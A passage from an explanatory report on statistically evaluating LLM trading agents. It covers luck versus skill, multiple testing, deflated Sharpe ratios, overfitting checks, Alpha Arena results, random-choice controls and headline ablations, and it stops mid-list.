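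Low statistical power also weakens findings that an agent lacks skill. An agent with a true alpha of 5% should get a t of 0.7 after one year, so a result that low is no evidence against skill. Wang's average over all 91 runs is stronger evidence of a lack of skill, because its interval extends only slightly above zero.

### Running the same agent again

In Wang's tests, the returns of two runs with the same model and period but different seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, over 54 pairs. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. The seed sets the code names that hide the companies in blind runs, but it does not fix the model's sampling. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points on average, over 24 pairs, though small code changes between the two versions may have added to that.

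If the returns of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. Six models of equal ability, each run once, would then show an average gap of almost 12 points between the best and the worst. Wang averaged several runs for some of the models, which should shrink the gap, but six equal models could still produce a gap of roughly 8.7 points.

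The same figure gives the standard error of the difference between two models' averages, which is 4.6 × √(2/k), where k is the number of runs per model. Confirming a true gap of 3 points at t = 2 therefore takes about 19 runs of each model. Those runs would settle which model did better on those particular days, but they would add no evidence about other days, because every run faces the same market.

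*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a large number of agents can add. The experiment ran 200 agents, built on four families of models, for seven trading days in October 2026. Each had $100,000 of simulated money, and most could read messages or notes from others in their group of ten. Only 35 beat SPY, which is more than nine standard deviations below the 100 expected if each agent had an independent, even chance of doing so.

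The agents were not independent, though. All 50 agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, including the ten that could not communicate, bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Across all 200 accounts, semiconductor stocks lost $111,947 and energy stocks gained $122,403. A different week for chip makers could have reversed much of the result.

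For n agents whose results have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. With 200 agents and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.9. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or 5 in this case.

### The best of twenty

Suppose 20 agents have no skill and their results are independent. Each has a 2.5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.96, so the chance that none of them exceeds 1.96 is 0.975 to the 20th power, or 60%. There is therefore a 40% chance that at least one agent appears to have a significant positive alpha. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of agents. Its last column uses Wang's standard error of 7.2%.

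| Agents without skill | Expected t of the best | Chance that at least one passes 1.96 | Best agent's expected alpha estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 14% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 40% | 13% |
| 32 | 2.1 | 56% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% | 18% |

The winner of a 20-agent contest would typically have an estimated alpha of 13% a year, even though its true alpha is zero. To bring the chance of a false winner back down to 2.5%, the evaluator must raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.0. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would then need 19 years instead of eight to have a 50% chance of passing.

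Correlation between runs weakens this effect. None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha in either direction. If the runs had been independent and without skill, four or five should have had one, and the chance of finding none would have been only 1%. But the runs cover just 18 combinations of model and period, and with 18 independent tests the chance of finding none is 40%.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

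Builders often select an agent in the same way before anyone else sees it, by trying many prompts and keeping the one with the best backtest. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how few trials it takes to produce a false result this way. With five years of data, the best of about 45 independent versions of a worthless strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1. By the same reasoning, four versions are enough with one year of data.

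Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction with two steps. The first is to estimate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless versions would reach by luck:

SR0 = √V × [(1 − 0.577) × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the versions, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with that figure:

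DSR = Φ[(SR − SR0) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns in the record, and Φ converts the result into a probability. SR and SR0 are per day if the returns are daily. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more frequent. Both matter for trading agents because an account that usually makes small gains and occasionally loses a lot can have a high Sharpe ratio until the first big loss.

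Suppose a builder tries 20 prompts on one year of daily data. Their yearly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 1.0. The best prompt has a ratio of 2.0, and its returns have a skewness of -0.5 and a kurtosis of 5. The bracket in the first formula is 1.90, so luck alone should produce a best ratio of about 1.90. Dividing by √252 gives daily values of 0.126 for SR and 0.120 for SR0. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.54, close to even odds. If the builder had tried only this one prompt, SR0 would be zero and the same record would score 0.97. With 20 prompts, the winner would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.7 to score 0.95.

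The weak point is N. The builder has to count every version that could have been published, including abandoned prompts, other models and other stock lists, and readers usually cannot check the count. Versions that trade almost identically should not count separately, so even an honest builder has to estimate N. Harvey (2013) also uses the number of tests to calculate how large a "haircut" to take from a reported Sharpe ratio.

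### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different way to judge a selection procedure is to apply it to part of the data and see how the winner does on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define overfitting in these terms. It is the probability that the version with the best result in the data used for choosing ranks below the median of all versions in the remaining data. They estimate it as follows:

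- Put the daily returns of all N versions side by side, with one row per day.
- Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16, and keep the days inside each block in order.
- For every way of choosing half of the blocks, find the version that did best in that half and record its rank in the other half.
- Compute the share of cases in which that version ranked below the median.

There are 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 blocks, but only six ways to choose half of four, which is few enough to work through by hand. The next table shows the quarterly returns, in percent, of four invented agents.

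| Agent | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +14 | -2 | -3 | -1 | +8 |
| X | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +7 |
| Y | -3 | +3 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Z | -1 | -1 | +3 | -3 | -2 |

W wins the year. For each pair of quarters, the evaluator picks the agent with the highest sum over those two quarters and checks its rank in the other two.

| Quarters used for choosing | Chosen agent | Place in the other quarters |
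|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | W | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | W | 3rd |
| 1 and 4 | W | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | X | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | Y | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | X | 2nd |

In four of the six cases the chosen agent finished in the lower half of the field, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 67%. W ranked first for the year because of one good quarter, and anyone who picked it for that quarter would have been disappointed by its results in the others.

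In one of Bailey and colleagues' examples, every chosen version had a Sharpe ratio between 1 and 3 in the data used for choosing, but about 78% of them lost money in the rest of the data. The estimated probability of overfitting was 74%, compared with 4% for a real investment strategy. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when this probability exceeds 5%, and using many more than ten versions, because the ranks are otherwise too coarse.

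The estimate evaluates the method of choosing a version, not the versions themselves. A high value can mean that all the versions are worthless, or that they are all equally good, so their ranking is noise. A low value does not guarantee a profit, because the best of several losing versions may consistently lose less than the others.

The blocks should be continuous stretches of time, since neighbouring days resemble each other. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports on tests that scored AI futures-trading agents on how well they ranked contracts. In 26 of 28 runs, the rank correlation was more than 0.2 higher on randomly chosen validation days than on private test data. The gaps were narrower when the validation data followed in chronological order.

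### Testing a whole leaderboard

Researchers on mutual funds met the winner's problem decades before AI contests did, because among thousands of funds some will always have an impressive record. In *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006) asked how good the best funds would look if no fund had any skill. They answered by simulation, with a method known as the bootstrap. For a leaderboard of trading agents it would work like this:

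- Run the factor regression for every agent and keep its alpha, t-statistic, exposures and daily remainders.
- Subtract each agent's alpha from its daily returns, which gives a set of agents with the same habits and volatility but no skill.
- Draw days at random, with replacement, until the artificial record is as long as the real one. Use the same days for all the agents, and draw stretches of several days if nearby days are related.
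- Repeat the regressions on the artificial record and note the highest t-statistic.
- Do this 10,000 times, and count how often the highest artificial t-statistic beats the real winner's.

Suppose 20 agents take part and the best has a t of 2.3, which a single agent would have a 1% chance of reaching by luck. If the agents trade independently, the simulation should find a winner at least that good in about 19% of the artificial records. If they trade so similarly that they amount to three independent agents, the figure is about 3%. The simulation draws the same days for every agent, which accounts for how similarly they trade, so nobody has to guess the effective number of agents.

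Fama and French (2010) used this joint drawing in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, while the main test of Kosowski and colleagues drew each fund's remainders separately. Kosowski and colleagues found that a sizable minority of US fund managers between 1975 and 2002 picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, but Fama and French, with data from 1984 to 2006, concluded that few did. After adding the funds' expenses back, Fama and French did find signs of real skill, and of its opposite, in the extreme tails. Conclusions about skill on a leaderboard will therefore probably depend somewhat on the details of the bootstrap, so evaluators should publish those details.

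The method can't make up for a short record. A 17-day contest gives only 17 days to draw from, and if the market didn't crash on any of them, no artificial record will include a crash. The simulation must also include agents that dropped out or were removed by the organiser, for the same reason that N must include abandoned prompts.

### Alpha Arena, season 1

Nof1's Alpha Arena is the best-known leaderboard of trading agents. It has had two seasons so far.

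| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | 20 November to 3 December 2025 |
| Accounts | 6 models, one account each | 8 models, four accounts each |
| Stake | $10,000 per account, $60,000 in total | $10,000 per account, $320,000 in total |
| Assets | Contracts on six cryptocurrencies | Tokens that follow six US technology stocks and the Nasdaq 100 |
| Leverage | Up to 20-fold | Varied by contest, with one that lifted the limit |
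| Profitable accounts | 2 of 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Combined result | Loss of 28% to 30% | Loss of about a third |

In the first season the models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. The models received prices, volumes and indicators, but no news. There are two versions of the final standings. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) lists returns, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances posted by Azhang, Nof1's founder.

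| Model | Return (Sina) | Final balance (ForkLog) | Return implied by the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -30.8% | $5,799 | -42.0% |
| Grok 4 | -45.3% | $4,208 | -57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -56.7% | $5,445 | -45.6% |
| GPT-5 | -62.7% | $4,126 | -58.7% |

The versions agree on the top three and last place, but they swap Grok and Gemini, and some returns differ by more than 10 points. The versions may come from different times, since accounts with this much leverage can move that far within hours.

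The rankings changed a lot during the 17 days. Less than three days into the season, Claude's account was up 23% and its bitcoin trade was about to reach its profit target. The account held positions worth about $91,000, 7.4 times its value, so a 4% fall in the coins it held would have cut its value by about 30%. It finished down between 31% and 42%. DeepSeek was up more than $13,000 at one point, according to ForkLog, but ended with a profit of $489. Someone picking a winner in the first week could have chosen either of them.

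For a rough estimate of the role of luck, assume an account holds coins worth five times its value and the coins move by about 3% a day. The account then moves by about 15% a day, and the standard deviation of its return over 17 days is 15% × √17, or 62%. The winner's 22% return is about a third of one standard deviation above zero. If six independent accounts had no skill and paid no fees, the expected return of the best one would be far above 22%.

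One of Nof1's reasons for allowing leverage was that it speeds up outcomes and therefore feedback. Leverage does make an account's balance change faster, but it multiplies an agent's alpha and the standard error of that alpha by the same factor, so the t-statistic does not change. A 17-day contest with 20-fold leverage therefore provides no more evidence of skill than an unleveraged one of the same length.

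Much of the press nevertheless treated the standings as a result about countries, because both profitable models were Chinese and the other four were American. Jiemian, for example, published *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Asianet Newsable took the outcome as evidence that Chinese systems were beginning to rival American ones. If the two profitable models had been a random pair out of the six, the chance that both would be Chinese would have been 1 in 15. That is not a small probability for a pattern that people noticed only afterwards, when they could have noticed other patterns instead.

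### Season 1.5

The next season came closer to an experiment. Each of the eight models traded in four parallel contests, with a separate account for each:

- New Baseline had no special conditions.
- Monk Mode required strict stop-losses.
- Situational Awareness showed each model the balances and ranks of its rivals.
- Max Leverage lifted the limit on leverage.

Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day with an average profit of more than $500, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. Grok 4.20 eventually won. Sina reported that it made 34.6% in Situational Awareness and 12.1% over its four accounts.

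The 34.6% is the best of 32 results, so it probably overstates what the model can do. Grok's other three accounts returned 3.7%, 1.9% and 0.5%, according to the news site Aigazine. Its figures seem to come from a slightly different moment, as the four accounts average 10.2%. Grok's results over the same two weeks therefore differed by up to 34 points between prompts. The three smaller gains are probably a better guide to Grok's next contest than the large one.

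Grok made a profit in all four contests, but whether that is evidence of skill depends on how independent its four accounts were. Six of the 32 accounts were profitable, so a single account had about a 19% chance of making a profit. If all the accounts were independent, the chance that any of the eight models would profit in all four contests was only about 1%. But Grok's accounts traded the same seven assets over the same days, using the same underlying model. If they moved in complete lockstep, the four results would count as one, and one profitable model in eight would not be unusual. The actual chance lies between these extremes, and estimating it would require the accounts' daily returns.

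The winners of season 1 did not repeat their success in season 1.5. According to Aigazine, shortly after season 1.5 ended, Qwen3-Max had $5,953 and DeepSeek had $5,940 for every $10,000 they started with, while GPT-5.1 had $8,912. The assets, data and prompts had all changed, so this does not prove that the first result was luck. But someone who had used the season 1 leaderboard to choose a model for season 1.5 would have lost about 40%.

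### What the standings can show

In a post written while season 1 was running, Nof1 reported that the models' rankings had varied from run to run, but that their trading habits had been consistent across several trials before the launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, whereas Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Qwen took the largest positions and stated the highest confidence, while GPT-5 stated the lowest confidence, though confidence seemed unrelated to results. Gemini usually traded the most and Grok the least.

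Habits are easier to measure than skill because a short contest contains many more observations of them. In season 1, Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen 43, according to Sina. If trades arrived independently, the difference of 195 would have a standard error of about 17 and a t-statistic above 11. Trades tend to cluster, but even if that made the variance ten times larger, the t-statistic would still be 3.7. No difference in returns over the same 17 days has a t-statistic close to that.

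A clearly measured habit may not carry over to other conditions. Qwen traded sparingly in season 1 but made 1,418 trades in the Situational Awareness contest of season 1.5, where Grok 4.20 made 158. Sina points out that we can't tell from the contest whether Grok traded so little because it saw its rivals' ranks. Comparing that count with Grok's counts in the other three contests would help. Other habits lasted better. Azhang told Bloomberg, in the report carried by ThinkAdvisor, that in the later season Claude still tended to bet on rising prices and Qwen still readily used high leverage.

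Some of these habits depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Nof1 found the models very sensitive to small changes in wording. When its early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order. In early runs the agents traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 asked for exit plans and for fewer, larger positions. The standings therefore rank models under one prompt, which Nof1 chose after many attempts.

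The median of a leaderboard is more informative than its winner because it does not depend on who was luckiest. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading arenas and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, called the results of trading bots so far "indistinguishable from random" in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a post on the blog magis. He added that people who own a bot that works have a reason to keep quiet about it. Public contests may therefore leave out the best agents, and their results are weak evidence of what a well-equipped trading firm could achieve in private.

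Nof1 plans a longer second season that adds buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies for comparison, but it had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina. If it ran for 90 days instead of 17, the standard error of each agent's alpha would shrink by a factor of 2.3. Running several accounts per model under an identical prompt would also show how much results differ between copies of the same agent, which neither season has measured.

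## Comparing each trade with a random choice

A year of returns gives one estimate of alpha with a wide margin of error. The trade log for that year may list hundreds of buys and sells, and an evaluator can score each one by how the stock moved afterward. These scores need a baseline, because a purchase that gains 3% in a week is unremarkable if most similar stocks also gained 3%. The random-choice control provides this baseline by calculating what the same trades would have earned with randomly chosen stocks.

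### Skill spread over many bets

In 1989 Richard Grinold published a relation known in finance as the fundamental law of active management. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives it as

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is an account's return beyond its reference portfolio, divided by the volatility of that extra return. It is roughly the t-statistic to expect after one year, so the agent in the previous section with an alpha of 5% and a standard error of 7.2% had a ratio of 0.69. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and breadth is the number of independent bets in a year.

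Suppose an agent only predicts whether a stock will beat the market, and either outcome is equally likely. An information coefficient of 0.05 means that the agent is right 52.5% of the time. With 400 independent predictions a year, its information ratio is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. An agent that predicts the direction of the whole market once a month makes only 12 predictions a year. To reach the same ratio, it needs a coefficient of 0.29, which means being right 64% of the time.

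Under this relation, if the account turned every forecast into the ideal position, a trade log would be no better evidence than returns, because a test of the 400 forecasts and a test of the year's returns would both have an expected t of 1.0. Real accounts fall short of the ideal because they hold few stocks, cannot bet against the bad ones, or size their positions poorly. Menchero describes this loss with a transfer coefficient that multiplies the right-hand side of the equation. If the coefficient is 0.5, the expected t of the returns is 0.5 after a year and would take four years to reach 1.0. Scoring the decisions directly recovers some of the lost evidence and lets an evaluator look at buys and sells separately.

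Trading more doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to judge. *Quant 4.0* (2023) points out that loosening the threshold for trading raises breadth but may lower the information coefficient, because the agent had less reason to make the extra trades.

### Trades made on the same day

Breadth is the number of independent bets, and an agent that buys three chip makers on the same Monday has made close to one bet. The formula for correlated accounts in the previous section also applies here. Six purchases on one day whose returns over SPY have a correlation of 0.3 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 bets.

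When there are many stocks, even a little shared movement can greatly reduce the number of independent bets. In Menchero's example, 2,500 unrelated stocks give a √breadth of 50. If the stocks share one common factor with a volatility only 5% as large as each stock's own, √breadth drops below 20, so the 2,500 stocks amount to fewer than 400 independent bets.

Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as separate evidence made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, as if they had counted every independent trade six times. They now treat the market day as the unit. In the simplest case, this means averaging each day's scores and computing the standard error from the daily averages. If the agent trades every day and each score covers the next five days, scores from neighbouring days overlap, so the standard error needs the same kind of correction as in the regression.

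The rta-bench-1 results show how much correlation between trades can reduce precision. If a large stock's five-day return over SPY has a standard deviation of about 4%, the average of 9,101 independent trades would have a standard error of 0.04%. Wang's interval, computed with trades grouped by day, implies a standard error of 0.10%. Under the 4% assumption, the 9,101 trades carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

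### The control, step by step

Wang's version of the control handles one run of an agent like this:

1. For each trade, note the stock, its sector, the day and the direction (buy or sell).
2. Score the trade by the stock's return minus SPY's over the next five trading days, starting from the price at which the order filled. For a sell, reverse the sign, since selling a stock that then lags is a good decision.
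3. Average the scores of all the trades in the run.
4. Replace the stock in every trade with a random other stock from the same sector, keep the day and the direction, and average the scores again.
5. Repeat step 4 1,000 times. The agent's percentile is the share of random versions that its real average beats.

A run with only two trades is small enough to check by hand. The table gives the score of each choice, with the sign already reversed for the sale.

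| Trade | Agent's choice | Other stocks in the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a technology stock | +2% | +4%, +1%, -1% |
| Sell a bank | +1% | +3%, -3% |

The agent averages 1.5%. The six possible random versions average 3.5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5%, -1% and -2%, and the agent beats four of them, placing it at the 67th percentile. The mean across all six is 0.67%, so nearly half of the agent's apparent gain came from trading those sectors in those directions on that day.

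The control needs no factor regression because the random versions trade on the same days, in the same directions and from the same list of stocks as the agent. A rising market or a list chosen with hindsight therefore helps both equally. A run without skill is equally likely to land at any percentile from 0 to 100, so many such runs should average 50, with about one in twenty above the 95th.

For whole portfolios, Wang kept each run's daily weights, replaced every holding with a random stock, and repeated this 200 times. Unlike the average over trades, this version accounts for the size of each position.

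### The trades in rta-bench-1

Wang's 91 runs contain 9,101 buys and sells. Over the five trading days after each trade, the average score was -0.10%, with a 95% interval from -0.30% to 0.09%, and half of the trades came out ahead.

| Measure | Result | Expected without skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile of a run's trades (same sector) | 54 | 50 |
| Runs above the 95th percentile | 7 | about 5 |
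| Runs below the 5th percentile | 6 | about 5 |
| Average percentile of a run's portfolio (same sector) | 48 | 50 |
| Average percentile of a run's portfolio (any sector) | 55 | 50 |

The percentile of a skill-free run has a standard deviation of 29 points. If the 91 runs amount to 18 independent ones, as Wang assumed when averaging alphas, the standard error of each average is almost 7. All three averages are therefore within one standard error of 50.

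Slightly more runs than expected landed at the extremes. This may be partly because Llama 3.2 3B made only one trade in each of four runs. The 56 stocks cover 11 sectors, with about five stocks in each, so a single random trade has about a one-in-five chance of beating every alternative in its sector.

The stocks that the agents bought beat SPY by 0.18% over five days (t = 1.3), and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.32% (t = 2.2). Wang concludes that the agents tended to sell just before a recovery. The t-statistic overstates the evidence for this, because the comparison is with SPY and the stock list was chosen with hindsight. Judging by the returns of the equal-weight portfolio, a random stock from the list beat SPY by roughly 0.15% every five days, averaged over the three periods. That accounts for nearly all of the gain on the buys and about half of the gain on the sells. The remaining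 gain on the sells is about one standard error. After 20 days the bought and sold stocks had done about equally well, beating SPY by 1.01% and 0.94%.

Wang also checked what the agents traded on, by regressing each model's purchases on the numbers in its prompt. All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with a high news score, which the harness computes from the tone of recent headlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised the chance of a purchase by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, against an average chance of 3.0%. But the score's rank correlation with excess return over SPY in the next five days (its information coefficient) was only 0.004. Even with 400 independent bets a year, that would produce an information ratio of 0.08.

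### Traders who beat the random choice

The control detects skill in some traders. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar control to 783 professionally managed stock portfolios with an average value of $573 million, covering 2.4 million buys and 2.0 million sells from 2000 to 2016. It compared each purchase with buying more of a random stock the manager already held. Over the following year, the purchases outperformed the random choices by more than one percentage point.

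The sales did about 0.8 points a year worse than random sales of other holdings that the manager had not traded that day. This is the right comparison for an account that cannot borrow, because its owner has to choose which holding to sell to pay for a purchase. Wang's swaps draw on every stock in the sector, including ones the agent did not own and so could not have sold. A control for an AI agent's sales should draw only on the agent's holdings.

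Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute the poor sales to a lack of attention. The managers tended to sell the holdings with the most extreme past returns, good or bad. Their sales were much better on days when a company announced its earnings, which presumably made them think about its stock. Wang's agents also used a simple cue, mostly selling the stocks furthest below their 52-week highs.

One AI system, MarketSenseAI, has passed a test of this kind, run by its own builders (Fatouros and Metaxas, 2026, *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?*). Four language-model agents analyse a stock, and a fifth turns their reports into a recommendation. Each month the system rated 467 stocks from the S&P 500 and gave about 35 of them a "strong buy". From September 2024 to March 2026, holding the "strong buy" stocks earned 2.18% a month, while holding all 467 equally earned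 1.15%. The "strong buy" stocks beat 99.7% of 10,000 random portfolios with the same dates and number of stocks. In the same test on 94 stocks from the S&P 100 over 35 months, they beat only 83% (p = 0.17).

These random portfolios did not match the sectors of the real picks. Financial companies made up 21.8% of the strong buys but 15.1% of the list, so part of the gain may come from holding more banks and insurers. The strong buys beat the full list in 11 of the 19 months covered. Comparing them with random portfolios is still better evidence than a return alone, because it rules out the market's rise and the choice of stock list as explanations.

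Fatouros and Metaxas also handle dependence between stocks well. They compute one information coefficient per month and test the average. That average was 0.489 times the standard deviation of the monthly values, which over 19 months gives a t-statistic of 0.489 × √19 = 2.1. Treating every rating as an independent observation would have made the result look far more certain.

### Removing the headlines

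An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. A return depends on the model, the prompt, the account rules and the market together, so it can't show what any one of them contributed. If an agent earns 8% with headlines and 8% without them, the headlines added nothing to its return, even if the agent often mentions them.

Wang ran two such tests on rta-bench-1, using GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with three seeds in each of the three periods. In one test, the prompt contained no news. In the other, each stock with news received the headlines of another stock, rewritten to carry the first stock's code name. Swapping headlines keeps the amount and style of the news but makes the content wrong, which tests whether the agent benefits from what the headlines say. The table shows the change from normal runs with the same model, period and seed, with 95% intervals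 in brackets.

| Change | Return (points) | Average five-day score per trade (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | -0.3 (-3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (-0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another stock's headlines | -2.2 (-5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (-0.05 to +0.38) |

None of the four changes had a measurable effect. But the intervals are wide, so the tests can't rule out that headlines added three points per period, which would matter to an owner. The scores per trade point slightly the other way.

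The agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their trades in the normal runs. An agent's stated reasons can therefore be a poor guide to what makes its trades good or bad. The sales show this even more clearly. With headlines, the agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had just received bad news and 20.3% of the others. Without headlines, they sold 31.2% and 23.7%. In the runs without headlines they could not have known about the bad news, so they were presumably reacting to the falling price.

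Other ablations give mixed results on the value of news. In *StockBench* (2025), returns fell when the researchers removed news and then company accounts. Kimi-K2 performed fairly well without the news, while GPT-OSS-120B did much worse. In *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026), removing the news agent from a system of specialised agents raised its Sharpe ratio by 0.12 to 0.29 at all five portfolio sizes. An options-trading model in *SOTA* (2026) returned 18.32% when its reinforcement learning left out the news and -2.72% when it included it.

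The systems differ, so the results may all be correct. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Runs of the same agent vary so much that an ablation with one run per version will often show a difference of several points even when the change has no effect. Barton and colleagues recommend comparing two identical versions first. In their system, identical prompts produced results about $3,500 apart, and they treat any smaller difference as noise.

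In a different test, Yu and colleagues delayed their agents' decisions by several days. Results got worse, which they take as evidence that the agents do not act randomly. The test does show that the decisions depended on current information. But in a market with strong trends, a delay would probably also hurt a simple rule that buys recent winners, so an agent could pass the test without much skill.

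### The memecoin fleet

The earlier of Barton and colleagues' two systems ran from late February to mid-March 2026, with 3,505 accounts holding real cryptocurrency. Every account used the same model, Qwen3-235B, to trade 12 memecoins, which are tokens with little purpose besides speculation. The median account ended with 49% of its starting money. The high fee on every swap would have hurt any active strategy, and the contest rules periodically eliminated the weakest token.

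Many agents made the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 accounts that traded bought the same token within one hour. The portfolios also became more alike as the contest went on. As with the 200 agents in the previous section, there were far fewer independent bets than accounts.

### The crypto-futures fleet and human traders

Barton and colleagues compared the several hundred agents in their later system, which traded crypto futures, with 1,961 human traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices the agents used. The table covers the days up to 15 August.

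| Measure | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades (4 days) | 353 | 16,009 |
| Share of trades with a gain | 41% | 50% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Median return per trade | -0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of entries that bet on rising prices | about 78% | about 60% |

The nine-point gap in win rate is less certain than it looks. For 353 independent trades, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Widening it by the factor of 2.5 that Barton and colleagues found gives 6.5 points, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. They report that their headline findings hold up when they group errors by day, but four days give only four groups, which makes this a weak check. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the humans did, so a few days of falling prices would have lowered their win rate even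 if they were equally skilled. The fleet's loss of $217,000 over seven weeks is firmer evidence that the agents did badly.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

The longer record covers 6,400 closed positions from 8 June to 24 July and shows one source of the losses. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six equal groups by how much the coin's price had moved over the previous 24 hours.

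| Group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | -0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.2% | -0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | 4.6% | -0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | 3.9% | -0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | 3.6% | -0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | -0.98% |

Liquidation is when the exchange closes a leveraged position because losses have nearly used up the money behind it. The agents' median leverage was 5.0 in every group, and they put somewhat more money into the more volatile coins. Keeping risk the same across groups would have meant cutting leverage from 5 in the calmest group to about 0.9 in the most volatile.

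Leverage mostly followed a risk setting that the user had chosen in advance. Asking the model to state its liquidation price did not help. Agents that stated it were liquidated more often than those that didn't, probably because they were the ones planning aggressive trades.

A comparison with random choice also shows how the agents picked coins. The prompt listed nine coins: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. These made up 46.5% of the agents' entries, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had picked at random from all available coins. The agents entered the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not. Barton and colleagues favour this kind of measure because it compares choices rather than profits. Market movements add no noise to it, so a day of data can be enough.

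After a coin had risen more than 0.75% in an hour, the agents also entered 2.46 times as often as expected by chance. Those picks earned 0.08% less over the next hour than random picks would have.

### Replaying 416 decisions

Barton and colleagues then asked whether a better model would have helped. In June 2026 they replayed 416 situations from seven days of the live system, giving Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models the same prompts. They scored each answer by regret, the amount by which it fell short of the best achievable result. The three models' average regret ranged from 2.633% to 2.644%, and none of the differences was close to significant.

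The models differed in consistency. In a variant where they had to trade, the researchers gave each model every situation three times. Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of the situations, and the Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Yet the models' choices were on average no better or worse than random picks, with average ranks between the 49th and 51st percentiles. Answering the 416 situations cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model.

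All the models faced the same situations, so differences in market luck between them cannot explain the result. But seven days contain only a few independent bets, so the test could have missed a modest difference in skill. The test also used a fixed prompt. If that prompt holds no useful information about the next few hours, a stronger model can't use it to trade better than a weaker one, and the test can't show what the stronger model would do with better data or more time to research.

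### Null results and retractions

Barton and colleagues looked for an edge in many other ways and found none. Neither the roughly 77,000 candidate trading signals nor the recommendations of an added research agent predicted outcomes better than chance. When they split the fleet by strategy, prompt and starting date, no group's average result was reliably above zero. An agent's rank in one period had a correlation of only 0.018 with its rank in the next, so a user who copied past winners would have gained nothing.

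They had earlier believed in three positive findings and had to retract all of them. Two were groups of agents that seemed to be the only profitable ones, until a check of the calendar showed that the groups had simply traded on different days. The researchers turned these mistakes into 17 rules, and several apply to anyone who scores trades:

- Report every definition tested. When they tried 35 overlapping definitions of a signal, one of them looked significant, as chance would predict.
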